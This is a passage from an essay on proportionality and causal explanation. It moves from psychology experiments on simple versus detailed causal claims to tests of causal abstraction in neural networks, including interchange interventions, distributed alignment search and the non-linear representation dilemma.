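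The first experiment had 450 participants. The second had 483, who rated the short claim separately before seeing the detailed ones. The second experiment also used 55 per cent instead of 70. The table gives the percentage of participants who rated the short claim above the detailed claim about high sodium (or the equivalent in other versions). Information loss is Kinney and Lombrozo's measure of how much information someone would lose by using the short claim.

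| Experiment | Low-sodium figure | High-sodium figure | Information loss (bits) | Preferred the short claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| First | 70% | 85% | 0.03 | 21% |
| First | 70% | 98% | 0.31 | 10% |
| Second | 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| Second | 55% | 85% | 0.07 | 10% |
| Second | 55% | 98% | 0.41 | 2% |

When the extra detail made no difference, the short claim got a higher average rating than the detailed ones. When omitting the detail lost 0.03 bits of information, the ratings of the short claim and the claim about high sodium did not differ significantly. When the loss was 0.07 bits or more, the claim about high sodium was rated higher. Kinney and Lombrozo found no significant difference in these preferences between omitting part of the cause and omitting a background condition. They take this to support their view that proportionality and stability are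 both matters of losing little information. The support is fairly weak, since one comparison in the second experiment came close to significance (p = 0.055).

Even when the detail was useless, most participants rated the two claims equally or preferred the detailed one. The trend arose mainly because participants rated the claim about high sodium higher as sodium's effect grew, so they may partly have been rewarding a stronger cause. That would not explain why the short claim did better when sodium had no effect. Kinney and Lombrozo mention earlier experiments by Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues, in which people preferred more detailed explanations of particular events even when the less detailed ones were just as proportional. The results for general claims may therefore not extend to single cases.

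Kinney and Lombrozo's later paper, *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation*, reports three studies with 1,391 participants, who again preferred simpler causal models when other factors were equal. *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) adds a theory in which the best trade-off depends on how valuable the information is to a particular person in a particular context.

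It is less clear what these results imply about how we *ought* to explain things. Woodward thinks that how people reason about causes is a good guide to how they should, because evolution and learning have shaped their reasoning to be useful. In The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo use this view to object to (P*). If people sensibly give up some information for simplicity, a good theory should allow it, but (P*) always favours the fuller account of what the effect depends on. Woodward replies that he had in mind cases like the gas, where leaving out detail loses almost no information. He agrees that people often make such trade-offs but doubts that there is a single correct way to make them.

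His doubt seems justified. A regulator comparing cigarette brands needs to know about small differences that someone deciding whether to smoke can ignore. Ratings show what people think is worth including in a summary, but not whether they are right. By Woodward's own standard, causal reasoning is good if it helps people achieve their goals, so a better test would be whether people who use the simpler claims can predict and control outcomes well enough.

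### What a listener needs to know

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) derive the preference for "red" from the aims of conversation. On their account, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener make better decisions. They measure this by how much better the listener can expect to do after hearing the explanation than without it.

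In their version of the pigeon example, Bob has seen a pigeon peck at a scarlet target and wants to buy more targets that it will peck at. He doesn't know whether it also pecks at crimson, blue, both or neither, and considers these four possibilities equally likely. Alice knows that it pecks only at scarlet and crimson. If Bob gets one point for buying exactly the right colours and none otherwise, guessing earns him 1/4 of a point on average.

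If Alice says that the bird pecked because the target was red, Bob can infer that crimson would make it peck too. He can also infer that blue would not, because otherwise she would have said "because it was coloured". He buys the right targets and gets 1 point, so the explanation has a goodness of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. If she says "because it was scarlet", he infers that only scarlet would make it peck, since otherwise she would have given a broader description. He then gets no points, so the goodness is −1/4, and he is worse off than if she had said nothing, even though her statement is true.

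Harding and colleagues account for the value of stability in a similar way. On their account, when speakers don't know how a listener will use an explanation, they assume the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in as many circumstances as possible. Suppose a house burns down only if it has a thatched roof and there is a drought. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that there is a drought 80 per cent of the time and that 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs. Changing the roof then affects whether the house burns in 80 per cent of cases, and changing the drought in only 10 per cent, so citing the roof is more useful. If either factor were enough for a fire, the figures would be 20 and 90 per cent, and citing the drought would be more useful. This fits experiments in which people tend to cite the unusual cause when both are needed and the usual one when either is enough.

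This account has the advantage of needing no separate rule in favour of proportionality. It also predicts exceptions, since "scarlet" would not mislead Bob if he already knew that the bird pecks at every shade of red. But the account presupposes facts about what depends on what, because Alice can help Bob only by telling him something true about the bird. It works better as a theory of which dependence relations to mention than as a replacement for conditional irrelevance. Someone who wants to control the pressure of a gas has no use for the positions of individual molecules, because those positions make no difference to the pressure once we fix the temperature and volume.

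### Explaining wars and depressions

Social scientists and philosophers similarly disagree about whether explanations in terms of social phenomena need to include facts about individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of explaining a war's outbreak by an economic depression. Methodological holists think such an explanation can sometimes be sufficient, while individualists think it must always include how the depression led particular people to form the beliefs and take the actions that brought about the war. *Proportionality and Nonreductive Explanations in the Social Sciences* (2026) uses proportionality to argue for explanations that do not reduce to a lower level.

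Whether this kind of argument succeeds depends on whether the individual details are conditionally irrelevant. The fact that different people could have lost their jobs in an equally deep depression shows only multiple realisability, which isn't enough. If the war would have broken out no matter who lost their jobs, we can leave out who did. But if it broke out only because so many of the unemployed were former soldiers, an equally deep depression might not have led to war, and the explanation should mention unemployment among former soldiers, though it need not name individuals. Where the remaining details make no difference, proportionality does not make the social explanation better than one that includes them. Holists who claim only that the social explanation can stand on its own do not need it to be better.

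## Testing a causal explanation of a neural network

A researcher can rerun a neural network as often as they like and change any number inside it, whereas nobody can rerun an economic depression with different people out of work. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with the weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and set every activation in a network with perfect precision.

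A full list of activations would be too long to help anyone. A short list of important ones would also be of little use, because a single activation rarely stands for anything a person would want to cite. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons from a small language model into more than 4,000 features, each a pattern of activation across neurons. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, and a human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Because there were about eight times as many features as neurons, many neurons must take part in several features.

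Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that we specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Researchers therefore have to discover the variables an explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these variables to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could see.

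### The procedure

Researchers usually start with a guess about how the network does a task, and then test the guess as follows:

1. Write a simpler causal model that does the same task with variables people can understand.
2. Choose an alignment map, which assigns a part of the network's internal state to each variable and translates the states of that part into values of the variable.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the part of its state that is assigned to some variable. Then run the network on another input, the base, and overwrite the same part with the saved state. This is an interchange intervention.
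4. Make the corresponding change in the simple model, by giving the variable the value it has for the source and working out the answer for the base.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network and the simple model give the same answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree. It can reveal differences that ordinary testing would miss. Two simple models may give the same answer to every question but different answers when a variable takes its value from one question and everything else comes from another.

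If the agreement is perfect, the simple model may be what Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call a constructive abstraction of the network. To define this, let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. Each variable in H gets its own set of variables from L, with no overlap between the sets, and a rule for translating their values. Variables in L that belong to no set are ignored. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that the rules can translate,

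translate(run L after i) = run H after translate(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the simple model.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. With each object coded as 0 or 1, a simple model of the task is:

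B₁ := 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ := 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

C := 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

B₁ and B₂ record whether each pair is equal, and C is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The network does the task with two layers of four activations each and an output:

h₁ := max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ := max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ := max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ := max(0, x₄ − x₃)

k₁ := max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

k₂ := max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

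k₃ := max(0, h₁ + h₂)

k₄ := max(0, h₃ + h₄)

Output := max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The network is right in all four kinds of case:

| First pair | Second pair | k₁ + k₂ | k₃ + k₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Unequal | Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Equal | Unequal | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
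| Unequal | Unequal | 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs are unequal, and the answer would wrongly be "no". They also can't be exactly −1, because the output would then be 0 when only one pair is unequal.

No single activation in the first layer corresponds to B₁. For example, h₁ is 1 if the first pair is (1,0), but it is 0 both for (0,1), which is unequal, and for (0,0), which is equal. The alignment map therefore assigns both h₁ and h₂ to B₁ and translates them as "equal" if they have the same value and "unequal" if they don't. It treats h₃ and h₄ in the same way for B₂. Nothing in the simple model corresponds to the second layer.

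Now suppose the source is (1,0,0,0) and the base is (0,0,0,0). On the source, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. If we put these values into the run on the base, k₁ and k₃ become 1, k₂ and k₄ stay at 0, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "no". In the simple model, B₁ is set to its source value, 0, and B₂ keeps its base value, 1, so C is 0, which is also "no".

The first swap isn't a very demanding test, because the network also answers "no" on the source itself. We can make the test harder by using (0,0,0,1) as the base. The network answers "no" on both the base and the source when we run them separately. But after the swap, h₁ and h₄ are both 1, so k₁ and k₂ are 0 and k₃ and k₄ are 1. The sum is −1.98, the output is 0 and the answer becomes "yes". The simple model predicts this, because both of its variables now have the value "unequal".

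There are 16 possible inputs, so we can swap the first pair's hidden state in 16 × 16 = 256 ways, and the network and the simple model agree every time. If we had aligned B₁ with h₁ alone and swapped only h₁, they would still have agreed on 176 of the 256 swaps, or about 69 per cent, even though this alignment is wrong. An accuracy of 69 per cent therefore means little until we know what a bad alignment would score.

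We can check every case in a network this small, but not in a language model. *PLOT* (2026) therefore treats high accuracy as support for an alignment on the pairs tested, not as proof of an exact abstraction. The score also depends only on final answers. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, the simple model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph affect the score only through the answer they lead to.

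### Abstraction and proportionality

An abstraction discards only detail that makes no difference to the rest of the simple model. The first pair can be unequal in two ways, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 or the other way round, and both have the same effect on the answer, so B₁ has determinate intervention effects. Because total cholesterol lacks determinate intervention effects, no model from total cholesterol to the risk of heart disease could be a constructive abstraction of the model with LDL and HDL.

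Proportionality also rules out any variable finer than the effect requires, but a constructive abstraction can be much finer. For example, we could replace B₁ with a three-valued variable that records whether the first object's number is larger, the second's is larger, or the two are equal. The resulting model would pass every test that the original passes, though it makes a distinction that never affects the answer. The network even counts as an abstraction of itself. In Yablo's terms, abstraction guarantees that the stated cause is enough for the effect, but not that it was required.

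An abstraction can also leave out too much. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues break abstraction down into three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging the values of a variable. If we ignore B₁ and B₂, we get a model that goes straight from the four inputs to the answer. This is still a good abstraction, and it may be all we need to explain why changing an object changed the answer. But we can't learn from it whether the network compares the objects within each pair first. So we have to decide what we want explained before we can choose among the abstractions that pass.

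If h₁ and h₂ were both 1, the alignment map would translate this as "equal", but the network would treat the pair as unequal. No input produces that state, and the definition lets us leave it untranslated, but an experimenter could still create it by setting the activations by hand.

### Learning the alignment

The pair-comparing network was designed to be easy to take apart. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, when researchers trained a network on the same kind of task, they could not find sets of units that played the roles of B₁ and B₂, but they did find the two variables after rotating the activation space.

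A small example shows why rotation can help. Suppose two variables, E and F, are spread over two activations:

a := E − F

b := E + F

Suppose the base has E = 1 and F = 0, so a = 1 and b = 1, and the source has E = 0 and F = 1, so a = −1 and b = 1. We want to move only E from the source to the base. Swapping b does nothing, because it is 1 in both. Swapping a gives a = −1 and b = 1, which is the source's whole state, so F changes too. E is (a + b)/2 and F is (b − a)/2. If we compute E and F, swap only E, and convert back, we get a = 0 and b = 0. This state has E = 0 from the source and F = 0 from the base.

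Apart from a change of scale, the conversion from a and b to E and F is a rotation by 45 degrees. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the general procedure in the same way: rotate both states, swap the part assigned to the variable, and rotate back before letting the network continue. In symbols, if the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together carry the variable, the new state is

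h = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

Rᵀh gives the position of a state h along those directions. The formula replaces the base's position with the source's and does not change anything perpendicular to those directions.

Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds R automatically. It performs many swaps, compares the network's answers with those of the simple model, and gradually adjusts the directions to bring the answers closer together, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers can then test the directions on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

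That paper found perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two things are equal and the other on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the part of the state that seemed to carry entailment could be split into parts that carried the identities of the words, while the part that carried equality could not be split this way. So even a perfect alignment doesn't show whether the network uses the variable we named or a more detailed one that determines its value.

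Restricting the search to rotations rests partly on an assumption about how networks store information. The restriction has worked on many tasks, but Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, where it fails. In those networks, the direction of a pattern encodes which symbol occurred and its size encodes the symbol's position, so swapping along a direction affects every position with that symbol. Some restriction is still needed, because completely unrestricted alignment maps could match nearly any algorithm to nearly any network that does the task.

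### From Alpaca to Llama

The first application to a large language model came in 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was in the range. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues then tested four simple models of how it might do this:

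- It checks whether the amount is above the lower bound, and combines the result with the upper bound to get the answer.
- It checks each bound separately and says yes if the amount passes both checks.
- It finds the midpoint of the range and compares the amount's distance from it with half the range's width.
- It stores the range as a single item and checks whether the amount is inside it.

All four models always give the right answer, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish them, but swaps could. Suppose the base question is whether $2 is between $3 and $8, and the source question is whether $7 is between $4 and $9. On the first model, swapping the check on the lower bound should change the base's answer from no to yes, because the amount now counts as above the lower bound and $2 is below $8. On the third model, swapping the midpoint should leave the answer at no, because the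 source's midpoint of $6.50 is $4.50 away from $2, which is more than $2.50, half the base's width. For each model, Wu and colleagues searched for a part of Alpaca's state that behaved as the model predicted.

The first two models, which check the bounds, reached an accuracy of at least 0.85, while the other two peaked at about 0.72. Alpaca itself was wrong 15 per cent of the time, so 0.85 is roughly as high as one could expect. With a random rotation instead of a learned one, accuracy was about 0.50 for the first two models and 0.60 for the others. Learning the rotation improved accuracy by about 0.35 for the first two and only about 0.12 for the others. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the bounds, but it doesn't show whether one check or two is the better description, because the first two models did equally well.

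*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" It also covers weekdays, 24-hour time and ordinary addition. One swap takes the starting month from "six months after October" and puts it into "two months after April". If the learned directions carry the starting month, Llama should now answer December, two months after October.

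For all three kinds of calendar and clock question, swapping either the starting point or the number of steps gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time when the swap came just before a particular component in layer 18. When it came just after that component, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, apparently because the network had begun to combine the two inputs and they could no longer be swapped separately.

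Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out which month is six months after August by adding ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, like the numbers on a clock, which suggested that Llama moved around this circle to find the answer. Feucht and colleagues found the circle too, but not at the point where Llama combines the two inputs. When they moved the result of that step into an addition problem, Llama never answered with a month. In over 60 per cent of cases it gave the predicted number, which was 14 in this example, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100.

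The circle is an example of information that is present in a network but not used at the step in question. A researcher who only looked for patterns in the activations could easily have based the explanation on it.

The sums also complicate the search for a proportional cause. Both 3 and 15 lead to March, so if we want to explain only which month Llama names, we should group them, as causal feature learning would. But moving them into an addition problem produces different numbers, so the network still distinguishes them in layer 18. The network therefore reaches its answer using a finer variable than the coarsest one that explains the answer, and an explanation of how it gets there needs the finer variable.

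Learned alignments do not always work so well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) reports a search for the carried digit in arithmetic with four-digit numbers. The search used pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For two versions of a language model, the best swaps gave the predicted answer on only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent of new problems. The rates were also low on the problems used to select the swaps, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, so poor generalisation doesn't fully explain the failure.

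These models may still carry digits, because, as Wu and colleagues warn, a search can fail to find an alignment that exists. The carry might be in a different layer, in several places at once, or in a form that no rotation can isolate. As in ordinary tests for difference-making, a failed search is less informative than a successful one.

### Is the dependence causal?

All of this treats a network as a system of causes and effects, which Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues is strictly speaking a mistake. A trained network is a mathematical function, and the software that defines it is an abstract specification. Many computers can run the same network. If a memory fault changes one computer's answer, we say that the computer went wrong, not that the network is now a different function. So the network is distinct from the computers that run it, and only the computers contain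 causes.

Buijsman doesn't think this makes experiments on networks pointless. He finds that changes to a network can meet all four of Woodward's conditions on interventions if the conditions are restated in terms of dependence instead of causation. But the restated conditions no longer determine the direction of explanation. Computer scientists can find the smallest change to an input that would produce a different output, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would get it approved. They can therefore work out what the input would have been if the output had been different, just as one can work out the height of a flagpole from its shadow, even though the loan decision doesn't explain the application.

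Buijsman's solution is that software has to run in order. Any computer that runs the network must process the input before it reaches the output, and overwriting the output leaves the input unchanged. This gives the right direction of explanation, from input to output, but it seems to concede much to the causal view. If the output fails to explain the input because of the order in which computers carry out the steps, then causation supplies the direction that mathematics couldn't. Buijsman could answer that the order is already part of the specification, before any computer runs it, but he still relies on the causal links in actual computers to support this.

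A different objection comes from Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*. Topological properties concern how things are connected, or features of shape that survive stretching and bending. Rabiza argues that they can explain what a network does without being causes of it. He uses an account by the philosopher Daniel Kostić, on which a topological property F explains an empirical property G if four conditions hold:

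1. The system has F.
2. It, or something related to it, has G.
3. If F had been different, G would have been different.
4. F answers the question that was asked.

Rabiza's clearest example is a network that has to sort points on a line into two classes. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B has one part from −1 to −2/3 and another from 2/3 to 1. A network with only one hidden unit cannot do this. The unit can stretch or squash the line, but it keeps the points in order, so A always ends up between the two parts of B and no single cut-off separates the classes. A network with two hidden units can do it, because one unit can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to A if the first is on and the second is off. No amount of training could make the one-unit network succeed, because it fails for a mathematical reason.

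Rabiza also doubts that researchers can always break up very large networks into parts with separate roles, since each part may interact with so many others. They could still use topological properties of the whole network to explain its behavior. However, he admits that most of the studies he reviews show only a correlation between a topological property and performance. In one of the stronger studies, researchers found that networks arrange certain image filters in a loop. They fixed these filters in an ideal loop, trained the network on handwritten digits, and found that it did better on photographs of house numbers than networks with random or freely learned filters. This is good evidence that the arrangement affects performance, because the researchers intervened on it.

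Rabiza himself had defended the causal side in a 2024 paper, which treats descriptions of networks as mechanism sketches that name the parts and what they do but leave out the hardware. He counts the parts as real because the operations described ultimately correspond to physical events such as changes in voltage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks are formal objects, but point out that researchers study them as natural scientists study the world, by making conjectures and testing them in experiments. They want an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

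The Alpaca study shows why the intermediate steps matter. Its four simple models all compute the same function from questions to answers, so they would be equally good if we cared only about that function. Although Buijsman can say that an algorithm's steps are mathematical too, a researcher who overwrites an activation changes a number in a real computer's memory, and the later numbers change as a result. We can leave the hardware out of the explanation because it makes no difference which computer runs the network, just as an explanation of a gas's pressure can leave out individual molecules and still be causal. The causal reading therefore seems right for explanations of why a network gave a particular answer when someone ran it, as long as the hardware worked properly.

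The example with one hidden unit instead explains why no network of that shape could have succeeded. The mathematics is essential to this explanation, as it is to explaining why animals can't grow indefinitely large. But an engineer can make success possible by adding a second unit, so the number of units also passes Woodward's test for a cause. Rabiza allows explanations that are partly causal and partly topological, and this looks like one of them.

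## When incompatible explanations of one network pass the same test

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if matching a computation state by state is enough for a physical system to perform it, then nearly every physical system performs nearly every computation. Suppose a computation goes through the states A, B, A and C. In the same time, a rock warming in the sun goes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we let "A" mean r₁ or r₃, "B" mean r₂ and "C" mean r₄, the rock has carried out the computation. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

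Nobody thinks this explains anything about the rock. David Chalmers replied that the system must have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and that these must causally affect one another as the computation requires. The rock fails this requirement because our definitions don't specify what would have happened if it had started in B. Interchange interventions apply a similar requirement to neural networks. But Geiger and colleagues explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that Putnam's worry returns if researchers may use any alignment map.

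### One system in two sets of variables

Their example uses the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. In the simple model, B₁ and B₂ record whether each pair is equal, and the answer C is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. Now consider a system that works differently:

D₁ := 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

D₂ := 1 if the two pairs are alike, otherwise 0

C := D₂

D₂ depends directly on all four objects, so D₁ has no effect on the answer. Yet we can describe this system with B₁ and B₂ and lose no information. B₁ is the same as D₁, and B₂ is 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal:

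| First pair | Second pair | B₁, B₂ | D₁, D₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Equal | Unequal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | No |
| Unequal | Equal | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| Unequal | Unequal | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |

Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one redescription like this a translation. They count a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network.

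Suppose the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". To change B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ at 0, according to the table, we have to change D₁ from 1 to 0 and D₂ from 0 to 1. The answer becomes "yes", as the simple model predicts, and the model also predicts the result of every other swap. But the answer changed only because we overwrote D₂, which already contained the answer. Overwriting D₁ alone would not have changed it.

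Many people would deny that this system compares each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it implements that algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives an experimenter complete control over the answer. They add that such a claim can be true without explaining much. That seems right, because an explanation of the answer in terms of B₁ and B₂ would not show that D₁ is idle.

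### Why a perfect map nearly always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible for nearly any network and any algorithm for its task. In their setting, an alignment map re-encodes the state of each layer as a new list of numbers of the same length, and must be reversible. Each variable in the algorithm gets some of the new numbers. The theorem has five assumptions:

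- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All possible texts meet this condition.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some state that would produce each possible answer.
- The network is big enough for every variable to have a number of its own, in a suitable layer, with at least one number per layer left over.
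- The network gives the right answers.

These assumptions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly satisfy the second before training. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

1. Re-encode the states that can arise so that each new number, taken alone, identifies the whole state. This is possible because only countably many states can arise, while there are uncountably many real numbers.
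2. Each number now carries full information about the input, so one can work out from it the value of any variable in the algorithm.
3. A swap combines numbers from different runs. From the combination, work out what values the algorithm's variables should have after the swap, and therefore what the algorithm would answer.
4. Some state of the layer makes the network give that answer, and so do uncountably many states very close to it. Pick one that is not already in use, and have the map convert the combination into that state.

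The network then gives the algorithm's answer after any swap. But the map supplied a suitable state in step 3, and the network only had to turn that state into an answer. The same thing happened when we overwrote D₂. So if any map is allowed, we learn almost nothing about how the network works from a perfect score on the interchange test.

The theorem does not show that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a map found this way would work on other examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

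### What happened in practice

In the experiments, the non-linear maps were small, reversible neural networks. The network trained on the pair-comparison task was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the comparisons were much harder to find in its third layer than in the first two, as if the network had already combined them. With non-linear maps, the interchange test gave nearly perfect results in all three layers, so the results no longer gave a clue about where the network makes the comparisons. Non-linear maps even scored over 80 per cent on the interchange test when applied to an untrained network with random weights.

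For one algorithm, however, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples could match more than 99 per cent of them, but one trained on 1.28 million could match no more than 55 per cent. The map was probably too small for such a complicated re-encoding. Good maps for the other algorithms were not hard to find. Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on how hard these maps are to learn therefore applies mainly to the algorithm that copies the first object.

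In one task for language models, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. Non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The maps can succeed even though these models do not meet the theorem's last assumption, because the test scores only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can supply a state that gives the right answer.

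Linear maps gave more sensible results. For the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training and approached 100 per cent only at the end. A sufficiently complex non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate throughout, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

A further experiment is especially useful because the right answer was known in advance. The task was to say whether

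(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

One algorithm works out each bracket and then checks whether either is true. The other checks whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the remaining pairs is equal, and then requires both. The two always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm in their second layer and others to use the second. When they tested each network for both algorithms, the accuracies were approximately:

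| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bracket | Each bracket | 100% | 100% |
| Each bracket | Shared pair first | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Shared pair first | Shared pair first | 100% | 100% |
| Shared pair first | Each bracket | 65% | 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm both times with linear maps, but it could not distinguish the two algorithms with non-linear maps. This is good evidence against unrestricted maps but weaker evidence for linear ones, because the training gave each variable its own set of units, which is the easiest case for a linear map. Ordinary training may not separate the variables so cleanly.

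### Several explanations of a very small network

Even without elaborate maps, one network can have several explanations that pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual standards for explaining a network pick out a single explanation. They call this property "identifiability", a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data could fix its parameters uniquely. They use networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

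Researchers can search for an explanation in either direction. Some start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it could be running, as in the interchange test. Others start by finding a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then work out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach gives a unique result:

- They tested two algorithms for "exclusive or", and both passed the interchange test perfectly.
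- Each algorithm passed in several different places in the network.
- Many different circuits gave all the right answers.
- Each circuit had several interpretations that fitted its activations consistently.

These explanations answer the same question about the same network at the same level of abstraction, but they conflict over which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs. This makes them rivals, unlike lightning and climate change as explanations of a bushfire.

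Some cases of this kind may be less puzzling than they look. Here is an invented network for "exclusive or", with inputs a and b:

h₁ := a + b

h₂ := max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ := max(0, a − b)

h₄ := max(0, b − a)

Output := h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

We read an output above 0 as 1. If we delete h₃ and h₄, the remaining circuit still gives every answer correctly, by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. If we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, the remaining circuit checks whether a is 1 and b is 0, or b is 1 and a is 0. Both circuits pass the test, but we needn't choose between them, because the network contains both. This is overdetermination, like two rocks hitting a bottle at once, and the best explanation mentions both circuits. The choice is harder when the same units support two different interpretations.

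### Why proportionality cannot choose

Proportionality does not identify the right explanation here. It is a criterion for how finely to divide a given set of states, and the difficulty is that we can describe the same states with different variables.

Causal feature learning would put the four states of the system with D₁ and D₂ into two groups, according to the answer they lead to. In terms of the D variables, the groups are "D₂ is 1" and "D₂ is 0", which are the same as "B₁ and B₂ are equal" and "B₁ and B₂ are unequal" in terms of the B variables. The procedure correctly finds which feature of the system's state determines the answer, but we can't tell from this whether the system compares each pair separately. We also can't say that one description is too detailed, since each uses two yes-or-no variables and distinguishes the same four states.

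Franklin-Hall similarly objected to letting almost anything count as a variable. Woodward could reply that her strange variable combined distinct factors, because a blindfold would disable one and leave the others working.

This reply is less effective here. B₁ and B₂ can take every combination of values, as can D₁ and D₂, so both descriptions pass the usual checks on variables. If we damage the unit that carries D₁ and the answer never changes, someone who prefers the B variables can still describe the damage as a change to both B₁ and B₂ whose effects cancel out.

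We can reject that description only if we regard overwriting one unit as more basic than overwriting several in a coordinated way. That is reasonable for this system, but as a general rule it would exclude too much, because trained networks often spread a variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues mention admitting only "natural" mappings, and note that this would go beyond a purely interventionist account of explanation. So Franklin-Hall's challenge is harder to meet for neural networks than for pigeons.

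### Simpler maps, new inputs and representation

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the translation between the B and D variables. If we write 1 and −1 for "yes" and "no", a linear map must send opposite states to opposite states. But the translation sends the opposite states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are not opposites.

Linear encodings are also worth looking for because later parts of a network can easily use them. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although there are examples in small networks. Still, the restriction is hard to justify in general. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards linear encoding, but that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's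 own accuracy on the task, so even with a linear map, part of the score may come from the map rather than the network.

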